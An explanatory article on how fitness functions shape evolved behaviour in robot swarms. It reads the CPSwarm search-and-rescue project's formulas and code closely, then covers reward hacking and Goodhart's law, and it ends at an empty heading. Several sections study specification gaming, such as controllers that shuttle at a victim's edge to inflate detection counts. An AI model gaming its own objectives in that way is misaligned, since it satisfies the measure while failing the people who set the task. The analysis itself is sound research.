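# Fitness functions and evolved swarm behaviour: how a task such as search and rescue is specified and what evolution learns from it

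## How a swarm controller is evolved

Evolutionary swarm robotics programs groups of robots by artificial selection instead of having engineers write the robots' rules. A computer generates many candidate controllers, which are programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. It tries each controller on a simulated group of robots and gives the group's behaviour a numerical score, using a rule called the fitness function. It then breeds new candidates from those that scored best.

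A robot swarm is a group of fairly simple robots that work together without a leader or a central computer directing them. Each robot senses only what is near it, communicates only with nearby robots and chooses its own next move. Every robot has a role that another could take over, and usually all of them run copies of the same controller. Kuckling (2023) explains in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* that engineers hope such a group will keep working when some robots fail, others join or the surroundings change. This is still mostly a hope, as Kuckling also wrote that no real-world application of swarm robotics existed yet.

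Search and rescue is a common example of what swarms might be used for. IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, mentions it under four separate headings in an overview of the field. The work is dangerous, so some robots will be lost. Nobody can tell in advance how many robots it needs. It covers large areas with no working communications, and the surroundings may change, as when buildings keep collapsing after an earthquake.

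Engineers want a result from the whole group but have to program the individual robot. The instruction "search the whole building" does not specify what one robot should do when it has a wall on its left and two other robots ahead. Robots that turn away from their neighbours might spread evenly over a floor or pin one another against the walls, depending on how sharply they turn, how far they sense and how crowded the floor is. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019) argue in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* that, in the general case, nobody can derive the individual rules from the collective goal, because the interactions depend on circumstances that the designer cannot know beforehand. Methods exist for restricted classes of mission, but Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, also report no general one. Designers are therefore left with trial and error,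 which a person can do by hand or a computer can do on a much larger scale.

An emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole swarm that arises from local interactions and that nobody wrote into any single robot's rules. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) gives much the same definition and adds that no central controller prescribes the pattern. Researchers have not agreed on a more formal definition. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) say they may never agree on one, because they think what counts as emergent depends partly on what the observer already knows about the system. The informal definition is enough for following an evolutionary run.

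### One run, step by step

Suppose ten simulated robots have to find ten victims in a walled arena. Each robot drives forward at a steady speed and can sense walls and other robots. Its controller is two numbers, one setting how sharply it turns away from walls and the other how sharply it turns away from other robots. A negative number makes it turn towards them instead. This list of numbers is the controller's genome. Most real controllers are neural networks with hundreds or thousands of such numbers, but they are evolved in the same way.

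The computer starts by drawing the numbers at random for, say, four controllers. It copies controller A into all ten robots, scatters robots and victims over the arena, runs the simulation for two minutes, and counts the victims that at least one robot has come within 20 centimetres of. Then it scatters the robots and victims again and runs a second trial, because a poor controller can score well once by luck. The average of the two counts is the controller's fitness. The computer tests B, C and D in the same way.

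| Controller | Turn from wall | Turn from neighbour | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0.7 | −0.2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A's robots turn towards one another and clump, and D's steer into the walls and stay there. The computer discards A and D and keeps B and C as parents, which is called selection. It then creates the four controllers of the next generation. The first is an unchanged copy of B, so the best controller so far survives. The second is a copy of B with a small random change, called a mutation, which raises its neighbour number from 0.5 to 0.7. The third combines C's wall number, 0.7, with B's neighbour number, 0.5. Mixing two parents in this way is called crossover. The fourth combines B's wall number, 0.8, with C's neighbour number, −0.2, which a mutation then changes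 to −0.1.

The computer now tests all four in new trials. Suppose they score 5, 8, 6 and 5. The population's average has risen from 2.9 to 6. B has not changed, but its score has dropped by a point because the victims happened to lie in harder places. The computer repeats the cycle for a fixed number of generations or until some controller scores high enough. *Evolutionary robotics: what, why, and where to* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2015) presents the same cycle for robots in general, where the genome may describe the body as well as the controller.

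By the end of the run, the ten robots will probably fan out through the arena. Controllers whose robots avoided one another found more victims, so their genomes spread through the population. Neither number in the genome stands for fanning out, and the fitness function has no term for it.

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes a run that evolved controllers for two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in teaching. The robots had to find a feeding zone that they could detect only by driving over it. Two robots are too few to make much of a swarm, but the paper gives every setting. Each controller was a neural network specified by 1,768 numbers, and both robots used the same one. Each generation had 48 controllers, and each controller was tested in six one-minute trials. Its fitness was the fraction of the time that the robots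 spent in the feeding zone, averaged over both robots and all six trials. The ten best controllers passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 38 came from crossover between parents drawn from the best 25, with some random mutation. The run stopped after 150 generations.

That comes to 43,200 trials, which would take thirty days of continuous driving with physical robots. The simulation took about six hours on a desktop computer. Scoring the candidates still typically takes more computation than any other step, according to *SwarmCoDe* (2026), a framework for designing swarms of mixed robot types. Simulation also has a drawback called the reality gap, which is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on physical robots.

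### What reaches the search

In the invented run, selection uses only the last column of the table. The computer would keep the same two controllers if the victims were lumps of ore or dirty patches of floor. Within a run, the designer's goal affects which controllers reproduce only through the fitness function. Silva and colleagues describe this feedback as sparse, since it is a single measure of overall performance that doesn't show which turn or pause contributed to it.

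The designer also influences the outcome between runs. Birattari and colleagues describe a common practice in which the designer runs the evolution, watches the result, adds or removes terms in the fitness function, and repeats the process until the behaviour looks right. Most articles then present only the final setting. A published fitness function that produced the intended behaviour may therefore have followed several that did not, and the reader usually cannot tell how many.

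Even if only the score specifies the goal, the behaviour that evolves also depends on the rest of the set-up. If trials in the invented run lasted ten seconds, robots that rush straight ahead might outscore robots that search systematically. If every victim lay beside a wall, robots that follow walls would score best. If the swarm always started spread out, evolution would not select for the ability to spread out.

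Montes-Gonzalez has some evidence about sensors and arenas. The two e-pucks could each send a one-bit signal, and the receiver could tell which direction it came from. The fitness function gave no credit for signalling. In one run the robots also had a compass, an extra pair of inputs with the direction and nearness of the food. Signalling died out completely by generation 90, and the robots drove almost straight to the food. Without the compass, three runs with identical settings ended in three different places:

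- In one, the robots signalled almost only while on the food, so that the signal in effect meant "food here".
- In another, the signal worked as a beacon, on nearly all the time away from the food and interrupted now and then on it.
- In the third, the robots never signalled and each searched alone.

The best controllers of these runs scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.57, differences too small for the paper's tests to detect. Montes-Gonzalez then put them, without further evolution, in an arena 1.5 metres wide instead of one metre. The "food here" pair lost 5% of its score, the beacon pair 23% and the silent pair 36%.

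The percentages are weak evidence, because there was only one compass run and one run for each strategy, and the trials in the larger arena were also 50% longer. But one case is enough to show that a fitness function can fail to determine which behaviour evolves. Three ways of doing the task scored nearly the same under the same formula, and the difference between them appeared only when the arena changed.

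### The name of a task and the thing measured

"Search and rescue" is a task label, a name for the task. The intended task is what the designers want done, including the conditions they did not write down. They presumably want the robots to avoid running over the victims and somebody outside the building to learn where the victims are. The invented fitness function includes neither condition. Its count of victims approached within 20 centimetres is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended task because it usually goes with success.

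For some behaviours the gap between label and measure hardly exists. Vega and Nowzari define a group behaviour as a label for a region of measured values, and their running example is milling, in which the members of a group circle a common centre. They need two measurements. One is average speed. The other, which they call "circliness", takes the distance from the centre to the farthest member, subtracts the distance to the nearest, and divides by the distance to the nearest:

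circliness = (r_max − r_min) / r_min

A group is milling if its average speed is above zero and its circliness is exactly zero. A fitness function built from these two quantities would leave out little of what milling means. Rescue is harder to specify, because most of what people mean by the word has no obvious sensor reading.

Automatic design assumes that the controller with the highest fitness score will also perform the mission satisfactorily. Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, state this assumption and explain why it may not hold. A fitness function that measures only the final outcome may give the early search too little guidance. In the extreme case, called the bootstrap problem, all the early candidates score the same. A fitness function that also encodes how the robots should do the task is easier to exploit. And a fitness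 function that ranks finished solutions correctly can still lead the search away from the best of them, which researchers call deception.

Exploiting the measure is called specification gaming. The DeepMind article that popularised the term, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". If the invented fitness function counted detections instead of different victims, robots that rolled back and forth across the edge of one victim's detection range would outscore robots that searched the building.

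Despite the word "gaming", the back-and-forth controllers are not cunning. They reproduce because they score well, as good searchers would under a better formula. Krakovna and colleagues were writing about reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, but their definition doesn't depend on the learning method. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, alongside the reward, which fits what happened to the e-pucks. They also acknowledge that unwelcome loopholes and welcome surprises lie on one spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. A high score can't distinguish them, so somebody who knows what the task was for has to look at what the robots do.

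Several kinds of evidence help show how far the choice of fitness function decides whether the behaviour that evolves is the one people intended. A project's design documents and code allow a direct comparison between the named task and the formula used in the run, and surveys can repeat that comparison across many projects. Theoretical analysis can show when a higher score has to mean a better-performed task. Controlled experiments give the most direct evidence, because the experimenter changes the fitness function, keeps the robots and the arena the same, and compares what evolves. Case reports establish that high-scoring controllers can fail at the task, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, since people tend to write up the striking failures. Tests on physical robots, or in conditions that played no part in selection, can expose a controller that performs well only in the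 trials used to select it. Experiments that replace the single hand-written formula with something else, such as human demonstrations or a search for novel behaviour, give some idea of how much of the trouble comes from the formula.

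## One search-and-rescue project read closely: from task name to formula to code

The European Union funded the CPSwarm research project for three years from 2017. Its partners, a mix of universities, institutes and companies, built linked software tools for designing swarms of drones, ground robots and vehicles. They tested the tools on search and rescue, warehouse work and convoys of lorries, and published their design documents. For search and rescue, these range from a story about a burning power plant to the formula that evolution maximised. For the warehouse, they also include the script that computed the score.

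### What the project meant by search and rescue

*Final Swarm of drones demonstration* (Pari, 2020) describes a scenario in which an explosion has set a power plant on fire and an unknown number of workers are trapped inside. The fire captain sends in 15 drones and 8 rovers (wheeled ground robots). The drones look for casualties and for paths free of fire, and a rover checks what a drone has spotted before the control station sends help. Elsewhere Pari adds gas detection, live pictures for the rescue teams, and a swarm that copes when a robot fails or rubble blocks an exit. Speed matters because "a single minute can decide between life and death".

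*Updated swarm modeling library* (Rappaport, Brosse and colleagues, 2018) turns the mission into a procedure. The drones spread out and search while the rovers wait. A drone that finds a victim broadcasts the position, requests the available rovers' distances, selects the nearest rover, and follows the victim in case the victim moves. The chosen rover drives there, escorts the victim to the closest exit, and announces the rescue. The drone then goes back to searching. The paper reduces this procedure to three behaviours: coverage and tracking for the drones, and finding an exit for the rovers. A state machine connects them by specifying which events make a robot change from one behaviour to another.

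Splitting the mission this way makes it easier to evolve. Jdeed, Pitman and Elmenreich (2018), in *Initial CPS System Design Optimization and Fitness Function Design Guidelines*, known in the project as deliverable D6.3, recommend it whenever a goal proves too hard to evolve in one piece. They suggest a score for each behaviour:

- For coverage, count the checkpoints that a drone passes within a set distance and a set time.
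- For tracking, take the share of the time that the drone stays within a set distance of the victim.
- For finding an exit, take the average time needed to escort all the victims out.

Each of these is a reasonable proxy for its own part of the mission, but none measures how the parts work together. In the full mission, a drone that finds a victim stops covering the area and stays with the victim until a rover arrives, leaving the remaining drones to search the rest. A coverage score from trials in which no drone leaves the search doesn't measure how well the remaining drones do this.

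### The part that Jdeed and colleagues evolved

Jdeed and colleagues evolved only the coverage behaviour. They describe the task as flying over an area to locate the victims in as little time as possible, ideally with little overlap between the drones. The simulation, however, contains no victims. Its world is a square grid with 10 to 50 cells on a side, and each cell is free, holds an obstacle or holds a drone. At each time step, a drone can move to one of the four adjacent cells if that cell is free. A cell counts as covered once any drone has been there.

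Each drone has 12 sensor inputs, four that detect obstacles in the adjacent cells and eight that detect other drones in the surrounding cells. A neural network turns these inputs into two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of the next move. The network has one hidden layer, and every neuron is connected to every other neuron and to itself, so earlier readings can influence later moves. No input gives the drone's position or shows whether any drone has already visited a cell, so the drones can divide the area only indirectly, for example by turning away from one another.

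Jdeed and colleagues list six things that a fitness function for coverage could measure:

- the percentage of cells visited by the end
- how often the drones visited the cells
- the longest gap between two visits to a cell
- the time until the swarm has covered everything
- the share of drones working at the same time
- how widely the drones are spread

All six items on the list describe the swarm as a whole, not what a single drone contributes. Jdeed and colleagues implemented the first two, calling them coverage and redundancy. Earlier in the same document, they give search time and the probability of success as possible scores for search and rescue, but they tested neither.

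Each evolutionary run had 100 generations of 200 candidates. Jdeed and colleagues varied the number of drones from 1 to 16, the share of obstacles from 0 to 25%, and the size of the grid, always giving the swarm as many time steps as the grid had cells. That made 300 setups, 150 for each of the two fitness functions. They repeated each setup 25 times, for a total of 7,500 runs and about 150 million candidate evaluations.

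On average, the coverage score peaked at 75.83% and the redundancy score at 74.90%. Both took 23 generations to reach 90% of the maximum. Larger swarms and emptier grids gave higher scores under both functions. Jdeed and colleagues recommend the coverage function because it usually scored a little higher and is simpler to compute.

This is an odd way to compare fitness functions, because each swarm was scored with the function used to evolve it. The redundancy function subtracts points for repeat visits, so the same behaviour would score lower under it. Jdeed and colleagues also compared how much computation each function needs, how fast the scores rise and how sensitive they are to the settings. These measures help to assess an optimisation, but a fitness function could do well on all of them and still produce drones that are slow to find anybody.

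Their written guidelines have a similar gap, because they don't tell designers to check whether the team with the best score also performs the task best. The guidelines classify fitness functions along three dimensions, taken from earlier work, and advise designers to split hard goals, smooth the scoring, balance competing criteria and use simpler simulations early in a run. In one example, a team of football robots earns some reward for kicking the ball, since kicks usually go with goals. The guidelines also warn that heavily penalising an unwanted behaviour can prevent evolution from finding good solutions the designer didn't expect.

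### Two formulas that rank controllers alike

The formulas use a few quantities. V is the number of visits to a cell, n the number of drones, t the number of time steps, and F the number of free cells. The sums run over the whole grid:

C = (1/F) · Σ ⌈V / (n·t)⌉

R = (1/F) · Σ ⌈V / (n·t)⌉ · (1 − (V − 1) / (n·t))

C is the coverage score and R the redundancy score. The brackets around V/(n·t) have to mean rounding up to the next whole number. V is never larger than n·t, so the rounded fraction is 1 for a cell that some drone has visited and 0 for any other. This makes C the "percentage of visited fields", as Jdeed and colleagues describe it. Without the rounding, the fractions would add up to the same total for nearly any controller, leaving almost no difference in coverage scores for selection to act on.

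The extra factor in R takes off only 1/(n·t) for each repeat visit to a cell. With four drones and 900 time steps, n·t is 3,600, so a cell that the drones have visited ten times still counts for 99.75% of a cell.

Making the penalty heavier would not have helped, though. Jdeed and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their formulas in a few lines. Suppose every drone adds one visit per time step, whether it moves or waits. The visits over the whole grid then always add up to n·t. If the swarm has covered K cells, K of those visits were first visits and the other n·t − K were repeats. So the number of repeats depends only on how many cells the swarm has covered, and the redundancy score becomes

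R = (K − (n·t − K) / (n·t)) / F = C · (1 + 1/(n·t)) − 1/F

Within one setup, n, t and F stay the same, so R is C multiplied by a constant slightly above 1, minus a small constant. Any controller that scores higher than another on C also scores higher on R, so an optimiser that ranks candidates by score would choose the same parents under both functions. To change that choice, the penalty would need another form. It could grow with the square of the number of visits to each cell, so that ten repeats on one cell would lower the score more than one repeat on each of ten cells.

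The derivation depends on how the simulation counts a drone that is stuck in place, which Jdeed and colleagues do not specify. If waiting adds no visit, the equation no longer holds exactly. But the whole penalty is still worth less than one cell, so in any single trial the swarm that covers more cells gets the higher R, and redundancy affects the ranking only when swarms cover the same number of cells.

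The reported results do not quite fit the formulas. For the same controller, C minus R is 1/F − C/(n·t). Averaged over the project's settings, this is between 0.22 and 0.34 percentage points, but the reported gap is 0.93. Jdeed and colleagues attribute the gap to the penalty for repeat visits, but by their own formula that penalty is too small to explain it. The two functions had separate runs, so chance may account for some of the rest, although each average covers 3,750 runs. The code may also have differed from the printed formula, in which case the derivation wouldn't apply to the code that ran.

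If the code did match, the experiment compared two versions of the same function, so the nearly identical curves are expected and show very little about how the choice of fitness function affects behaviour.

### Equal coverage, unequal search times

A coverage score taken at the end of a trial does not depend on when the drones reached each cell. For example, two invented swarms each have two drones and 100 time steps on an empty grid of 10 by 10 cells. In swarm A, each drone sweeps through 40 new cells in the first 40 steps and then goes back over them. In swarm B, each drone flies seven times round a loop of ten cells and then crosses 30 new ones.

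| | Swarm A | Swarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered after 40 steps | 80 | 20 |
| Cells covered after 70 steps | 80 | 20 |
| Cells covered after 100 steps | 80 | 80 |
| Coverage score C | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Redundancy score R | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Average steps to reach a victim in a covered cell | 20.5 | 65.5 |

The last row assumes the victim lies still and is equally likely to be in any of the covered cells. Swarm B takes more than three times as long to reach the victim, but neither fitness function scores swarm A higher, so evolution does not favour it.

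Swarm B is contrived, and I doubt evolution would produce it often. A controller with little memory behaves much the same at step 10 as at step 90, so it tends to reach most of its new cells early. In small swarms, the time limit also makes coverage reward speed. A single drone on an empty grid has exactly as many steps as there are cells, so it can't waste time and still get a high score. Sixteen drones have sixteen steps between them for every cell, so they can waste most of their steps and still cover everything. Coverage is therefore the poorest measure of speed in the largest swarms.

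It is also unclear whether repeat visits are bad. Rappaport and colleagues expect some victims to move, and a moving victim can walk into a cell that the drones have already checked. They therefore list redundancy among the advantages of using a swarm for coverage, since it helps to avoid missing moving targets. Jdeed and colleagues had penalised redundancy four months earlier. They had also listed, but did not implement, the longest gap between two visits, which looks like a better proxy when victims move.

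### The warehouse formula and its script

By December 2019 the project had largely turned from evolving neural networks to tuning a few numbers inside hand-written behaviours. *Final CPS System Design Optimization and Fitness Function Design Guidelines* (Conzon, Jdeed and colleagues, 2019; deliverable D6.4) explains that tuning needs fewer computationally intensive simulations and gives results that are easy to put on real robots. Its worked example is a warehouse in which scout robots look for boxes and worker robots carry them to a storage area.

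A scout picks a random direction and drives until it meets a box, reaches the edge of the area or has gone a set distance. Then it picks a new direction. The optimiser could vary that distance from 2 to 10 metres in half-metre steps, and the numbers of scouts and workers from one to ten each. This gives 1,700 possible combinations.

Conzon and colleagues want to measure productivity, which they describe as the average time taken to bring all the boxes to the goal area. Their equations are

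t_avg = (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_nb) / n_b

score = 100 · (t_sim − min(t_avg, t_sim)) / t_sim

Here n_b is the number of boxes to deliver, t_1 and so on are their delivery times, and t_sim is the length of the simulation. A swarm that delivered everything instantly would score 100.

An annex contains the Python script that calculates the score after each simulation. The script averages the times of all messages labelled "target_done" in the simulation's log. If each message marks one delivery, the script averages over the boxes that arrived, whereas the equation averages over all the boxes that should have arrived. The two give the same result when the swarm delivers every box, but can differ greatly when time runs out first.

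Suppose the simulation lasts 600 seconds and has ten boxes. One swarm delivers one box after 60 seconds and no others. Another delivers all ten, at an average time of 300 seconds. The equation needs a time for undelivered boxes, but Conzon and colleagues don't specify one, so the last column counts each as taking the full 600 seconds.

| | Boxes delivered | Average time of those delivered | Score from the script | Score from the equation |
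|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, then nothing | 1 | 60 s | 90 | 9 |
| All ten boxes | 10 | 300 s | 50 | 50 |

The script ranks the two swarms in the wrong order. It can also lower a swarm's score for delivering another box. If the first swarm delivered a second box at 540 seconds, its average would rise to 300 seconds and its score would fall from 90 to 50. If a swarm delivers nothing, the script divides zero by zero and crashes, so the swarm's score depends on how the surrounding software handles the error.

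Neither Conzon and colleagues nor Soriano (2020), in *Final Swarm Logistics Demonstration*, reports that the optimiser exploited any of this. It had little room to do so, because it could change only three numbers and could not tell the robots to stop after the first box. I would still worry about the numbers of robots. Soriano writes that the project optimised them partly to keep robots from blocking one another. But the script could give a higher score to a crowd of robots that delivered one box quickly and then got stuck than to a smaller team that cleared the whole floor.

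This may never have happened. If the simulations were long enough for every team to finish, the script and the equation always gave the same scores. Soriano's account of the demonstration describes ten carts and seven robots, a number taken from the optimisation, but gives no scores for the losing teams. The mismatch is still a good reason to read the code as well as the formula, because an engineer who checked only the equation would have seen it divide by the right number of boxes and missed the mismatch.

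### What was evolved and what was written by hand

The project returned to search and rescue in *Engineering Swarms of Cyber-Physical Systems with the CPSwarm Workbench* (Sende, Schranz and colleagues, 2021), this time with measurements much closer to the task. In a simple simulation, the researchers scattered between 1 and 32 victims over the area and recorded when a drone found each victim and when a rover arrived. Search times fell roughly in proportion as they added drones. Rescue times fell less, because the rovers still had to drive the same distance.

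They also measured how long the drones took to cover different shares of the area, from 50% to 100%. Doubling the number of drones roughly halved the time. The last few per cent took by far the longest, since a drone that turns at random is unlikely to head for the one corner left. A more detailed simulation, which tested only coverage, gave similar results up to about 97% of the area.

For the hardware test, Sende and colleagues used one drone, two rovers and three printed markers as victims, in an arena of 7 by 2.85 metres. The robots repeatedly found and reached the markers over 21 runs. The generated code can therefore run on real machines, but a test with one drone could not show how several drones would divide a search.

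None of this tested an evolved search behaviour. The drones in the 2021 paper fly straight until they meet an obstacle or the edge of the area, then turn in a random direction. People wrote that rule and designed the state machine that switches the robots between searching, tracking and rescuing. The software then translated the state machine into code. Sende and colleagues mention that the project's tools can evolve behaviours, but they do not describe any behaviour in this mission as evolved.

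The earlier documents support the same conclusion. In October 2018, four months after Jdeed and colleagues had evolved their networks, Rappaport and colleagues proposed five hand-designed algorithms for coverage: random walk, random direction, flocking, fish schooling and cooperative sweeping. Their contents list includes an "evolved algorithm" only under finding an exit. *Final swarm modeling library* (Schranz, Sende and colleagues, 2019) allows for both "hand crafted" and evolved swarm behaviours, but its warehouse scouts follow the hand-written random walk, and the optimiser sets only the distance of the walk. Pari mentions a new coverage algorithm "optimized to minimize time" for the final demonstration with five drones, but doesn't explain how it was optimised.

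The project did evolve complete controllers for at least one other problem. In *Scalable Distributed Simulation for Evolutionary Optimization of Swarms of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sende, Conzon and colleagues (2019) used a test called EmergencyExit, in which three simulated robots had to leave an area through two exits without colliding. They also ran the evolved controller on physical robots. The robots only had to get themselves out, not escort anyone, although the test's name suggests the last stage of a rescue.

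Computing time was probably one reason for relying on hand-written rules. In the 2021 paper, 246 runs of the detailed simulation took more than 27 days on a laptop, or about 2.7 hours each. At that rate, an evolutionary run with 20,000 evaluations, the number Jdeed and colleagues used, would take about six years. In contrast, 200 runs of the simple simulation took less than five minutes, so evolving a search behaviour there would have been feasible.

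The meaning of "rescued" also changed. In the 2018 procedure, a rover announced a rescue after it had brought the victim to an exit. In the 2021 paper, a victim counts as rescued as soon as a rover arrives, so the reported rescue times exclude the trip to safety. Sende and colleagues say they simplified the mission to suit their prototype robots, but a reader who compared only the task names would miss the change.

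By 2021 the project was measuring how long the drones took to find the victims, which its coverage experiment had not measured. Sende and colleagues did not report this time for the networks evolved in 2018, so it is unknown whether selecting for coverage produced drones that find victims quickly.

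## Theory: when a higher score means a better-performed task

CPSwarm's coverage score was the same for a quick search and a slow one if both covered the same number of cells. The harm from such a flaw depends on which controllers evolution can find. Let U(c) be how well a controller c does what the designers want, and F(c) its average fitness score. Selection works in the designers' favour as long as F and U never rank two reachable controllers in opposite order. A controller is reachable if evolution could produce it, given the robots' sensors and motors, the form of the controller and the length of the run.

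Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a definition on this condition. They call two scores hackable if there are two controllers, a and b, for which

F(a) < F(b) and U(a) > U(b)

and unhackable if no such pair exists. They were writing about reinforcement learning, but the definition only needs two scores and a set of controllers to compare.

Take the invented rescue robots again, with the fitness function that counts detections instead of different victims.

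| Behaviour | U: different victims found | F: detections |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 4 | 6 |
| Sweeping | 8 | 9 |
| Shuttling at the edge of one victim's range | 1 | 40 |

If the robots can only drive forwards, for example, evolution can produce wanderers and sweepers but not shuttlers. F and U rank wanderers and sweepers in the same order, and the run ends with robots that sweep. If an engineer then adds a reverse gear, shuttling becomes possible, scores 40 and takes over the population, even though the formula hasn't changed. A longer run, a bigger neural network or a new sensor can make a fitness function fail in the same way.

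The quick swarm and the slow swarm have the same coverage score, F, but a tie does not make F and U hackable. They would be hackable if the slow swarm had covered one more cell, because it would then have the higher F and still the lower U.

Evolution selects controllers by their average score across trials, so a fitness function F that ranks every single trial correctly can still favour the worse controller. Suppose F is the square of the number of victims found. In any single trial, finding more victims gives a higher F. But a controller that finds 5 victims in each of two trials averages 25, while one that finds 9 and then none averages 40.5, despite finding fewer victims overall.

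### Four failures that look alike

An evolved swarm may perform badly because of the ranking, as the shuttling robots did. But there are at least three other possible causes, and they need different fixes.

Evolutionary search may fail even when F is consistent with U. Suppose a victim lies behind a long wall, U counts only victims reached, and F is higher the closer the robot ends up to the victim. A robot that drives straight at the victim stops at the wall, 2 metres short. A robot that goes halfway round the wall ends 6 metres away, and one that goes all the way round reaches the victim. F is consistent with U here because it ranks the full detour highest, and the other two robots are equally useless under U. Yet selection discards the robot that goes halfway, which may have been only a small mutation away from the full detour.

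A fitness function is deceptive when it guides the search away from the best solution. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, say this typically happens when the function fails to reward the intermediate steps towards that solution. They add that keeping the population genetically diverse may not help, because the fitness function would still misguide the search. Researchers are still looking for remedies. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, describe searches that follow the best immediate score and get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

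The search can also fail to start, which is the bootstrap problem. If F counts victims escorted to an exit, 200 random neural networks will probably all score zero. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) calls this the main cause of failure on complex tasks and describes it as a plateau, a region where no direction leads to a higher score. Selection then picks parents at random, and the population drifts. This failure can also occur when F and U never disagree.

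A third possibility is the reality gap. F may rank controllers correctly in a simulator where wheels never slip and sensors miss nothing, but the ranking may be wrong for physical robots. If every controller lost a fifth of its performance on physical robots, the ranking would stay the same. It can change when some controllers lose much more than others, for instance because they depend on a quirk of the simulator.

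Finally, F may score the wrong unit. This is rarely a problem in a swarm of identical copies, because the team's score is also the score of its single genome. When each robot has its own controller, the designer must choose whether to reward individual or team performance. A robot rewarded for its own count can raise it by taking victims that its neighbours were about to rescue, without helping the team. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017), for example, sets out individual and team versions of the same measures for three simulated predators hunting two prey.

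A few tests can separate these failures. Two of them need a sensible controller that somebody has written by hand.

| Failure | Test | Result that points to this failure |
|---|---|---|
| F misranks behaviours | Compare the evolved winner with the hand-written controller on both F and U | The hand-written controller does the task better but scores lower |
| The search fails | Compare the evolved winner with the hand-written controller on both F and U | The hand-written controller does the task better and scores higher |
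| F is right only in simulation | Run the evolved winner on physical robots | It does the task well in simulation and badly on the robots |
| F scores the wrong unit | Change one robot's controller and leave its teammates alone | The robot's own score rises while the team does worse |

If the search has failed, the scores across generations usually show how. They are flat from the first generation if there is a bootstrap problem, and rise and then stall below the hand-written controller's score if there is deception. A run that was too short can look like deception, so it should be extended before the failure is attributed to the fitness function.

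Most of these tests require somebody to judge U, and the designers may have chosen a proxy because U was hard to measure. But the judge only has to assess a few controllers, and a person can watch two swarms search a building even if they could not watch 20,000.

The diagnosis matters because fixing one failure can cause another. Doncieux (2014), in *evo to devo*, divides the selection pressures that designers add into goal refiners, which change which solution is best, and process helpers, which make the search more efficient without changing the best solution. A reward for kicking the ball, as in CPSwarm's football example, looks like a process helper, but it changes which solution is best if it is large enough for a team to get a higher fitness by passing the ball back and forth than by scoring goals.

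### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart's original remark was about monetary policy, and, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts, other people reworded and popularised it later. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal:

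- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for whatever error the score contains.
- Extremal: the link holds for ordinary cases and breaks at extreme scores. Detections and victims go together for robots that wander or sweep, but not for robots that shuttle.
- Causal: somebody acts on the measure without affecting the goal. If robots send a radio message whenever they find a victim, swarms that send more messages have found more victims. Programming every robot to send one each second raises the number of messages but rescues nobody.
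- Adversarial: somebody with other goals exploits the measure. A company that knows a fire service will buy the swarm with the best coverage score may tune its drones to the test arena.

Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as a form of selection pressure, and selection pressure is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. The adversarial effect requires another party with its own goals, and a population of controllers has no goals.

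To calculate the regressional effect in a simple case, suppose the true values U of 200 candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each score is F = U + E, where E is an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 200 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.75, so the best score averages 2.75 × 1.41, or about 3.9. Half of the variance in F comes from U, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, about 1.9. The candidate with the highest true value has an average U of about 2.75, but selection will often choose a different one.

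If the error comes from luck, such as where the victims were placed, more trials help. Averaging four trials halves the error's standard deviation and raises the winner's expected true value to about 2.5. Retesting the winner in new trials also gives a fair estimate of its performance. Neither averaging nor retesting helps if the formula overrates the same controller every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional effect the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for the expected error. In this example the correction halves every score, which makes the estimates accurate on average but does not change which candidate wins.

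If the errors are normally distributed, a larger search still finds better candidates on average. The highest-scoring of 20,000 independent candidates would have an expected score of about 5.7 and an expected true value of about 2.8. This depends on extreme errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normal. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the effect benign if stronger optimisation keeps helping, weak if it stops helping and strong if it does harm.

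A rare loophole can do similar damage. Suppose one controller in a thousand exploits a bug that adds 10 points to its score, regardless of its true value. A sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of containing such a controller, which lowers the winner's expected true value from 1.9 to about 1.6. A sample of 20,000 will contain about 20, and one of them will almost certainly win. Its expected true value is about 1.3, so the larger search produces a worse controller on average.

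The independence assumption is convenient but unrealistic, because a loophole's effect on the score depends on what the robots do. The 2025 paper on strong, weak and benign Goodhart effects gives a formal account without this assumption.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

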